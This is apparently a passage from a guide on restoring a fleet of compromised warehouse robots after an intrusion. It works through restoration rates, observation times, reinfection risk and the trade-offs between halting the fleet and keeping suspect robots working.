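Suppose the warehouse needs 40 working robots to meet its orders, so 20 can be out of service at once. Each restoration takes an hour: half an hour in one of the two bays, and half an hour while staff fetch the robot, unload it and prepare it. The two bays can take in four robots an hour. Staff then watch each robot before it rejoins the working fleet. The number of robots out at once is

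*N* = *r* × (*w* + *o*)

where *r* is the number of restorations per hour, *w* is the hours of restoration for each robot and *o* is the hours of observation. With two hours of observation, *N* is 4 × (1 + 2) = 12, which is within the limit. Taking in all 60 robots still lasts 15 hours.

With six hours of observation, four restorations an hour would put 28 robots out of service. To stay within the limit of 20, the staff have to slow down to 20 / 7, or about 2.9, restorations an hour. At that rate, intake lasts 21 hours.

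| Observation per robot | Robots out at once | Restorations per hour | Intake of all 60 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | 4 | 15 hours |
| 4 hours | 20 | 4 | 15 hours |
| 6 hours | 20 | 2.9 | 21 hours |
| 12 hours | 20 | 1.5 | 39 hours |

The staff can therefore extend observation from two hours to four without slowing the intake. The last robot returns to work at about 18 hours if observation lasts two hours, and at about 28 hours if it lasts six. The 12-hour watch on the first five robots would add about half a day to these times.

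If the staff keep the eight robots in the update log switched off for investigators and restore them last, only 12 others can be out of service at once. That is just enough to restore four an hour with two hours of observation each. With six hours of observation, the rate falls to 12 / 7, or about 1.7 an hour, and intake of all 60 robots takes about 32 hours instead of 21. Copying the evidence early and restoring the eight sooner would avoid most of this delay.

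### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that robots waiting for restoration can keep working. At the start, all 60 are suspect, so the warehouse can keep 40 working only by running suspect ones. If the staff consider these robots too dangerous to run, all work stops and resumes only as restored robots return. With two hours of observation, the first robot is back after three hours and the fortieth after almost 13.

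A complete stop also removes the limit of 20. If observation lasts six hours, staff could then take in four robots an hour and return the last one to work after about 22 hours instead of 28. If observation lasts two hours, stopping saves no time, because the bays limit the rate either way.

The calculation also assumes that restored robots stay clean. If suspect robots can still reach them and 10% of the restored robots become compromised again every hour, the number of clean robots never rises above 40, because at that point the fleet loses four an hour, as many as the staff restore. At 20% an hour, the limit is 20. The staff might not notice, because their intake list would still show all 60 robots as restored after 15 hours. Another bay would raise these limits, but the staff have to separate the two groups to remove the cause. If a restored robot fails a later check, they should therefore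 stop the intake until they know how it happened.

### A full stop or continued work

Staff should choose a full stop if people have to enter the area, or if the intruder could have altered the robots' brakes or speed limits and no barrier can hold a moving robot. A full stop is also reasonable when the goods can wait a day. It prevents compromised robots from doing further physical damage, but only if each robot has a safe way to stop and staff can keep it stopped.

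A precautionary stop can also harm people who depend on the service. In 2021, an intrusion into Colonial Pipeline's business computers led to the shutdown of 8,850 kilometres of US fuel pipeline. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the shutdown as proactive and says it caused a week of fuel shortages on the East Coast. Operators who have already separated their control systems from their business computers may not need to stop both.

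Keeping suspect robots at work is justified when stopping them would hurt someone, for example by delaying medicine, and staff cannot safely do the work by hand. The robots then need either speed and movement limits that the maintenance system could never alter or a strong barrier with nobody inside. They also need a single source of orders, their own chargers and a way for staff to cut their power immediately. The Enercon turbines are not a precedent for running suspect robots, because the turbines' local controllers were intact.

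If only goods and equipment are at risk, the operator can compare the cost of a full stop with the cost of continuing. If the operator needs 40 robots and observation takes two hours, a full stop loses about 315 robot-hours of work before 40 restored robots are available. At €100 per robot-hour, this costs about €31,500. If a compromised group could cause €1 million of damage, continuing is cheaper only when the chance of that damage is below about 3%. The staff should not use this calculation to justify a risk of injury.

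In the invented warehouse, one server could have altered every robot on an open floor, so the staff should stop the whole fleet unless they can put a strong barrier around the robots that must keep working. They can also reduce the number that must work. If urgent orders need only 15 robots, restored ones can take over that work after six and a half hours, instead of almost 13 for the full 40. Suspect robots would then run for about 71 robot-hours instead of 315, and staff with hand trucks might be able to cover some of that time.
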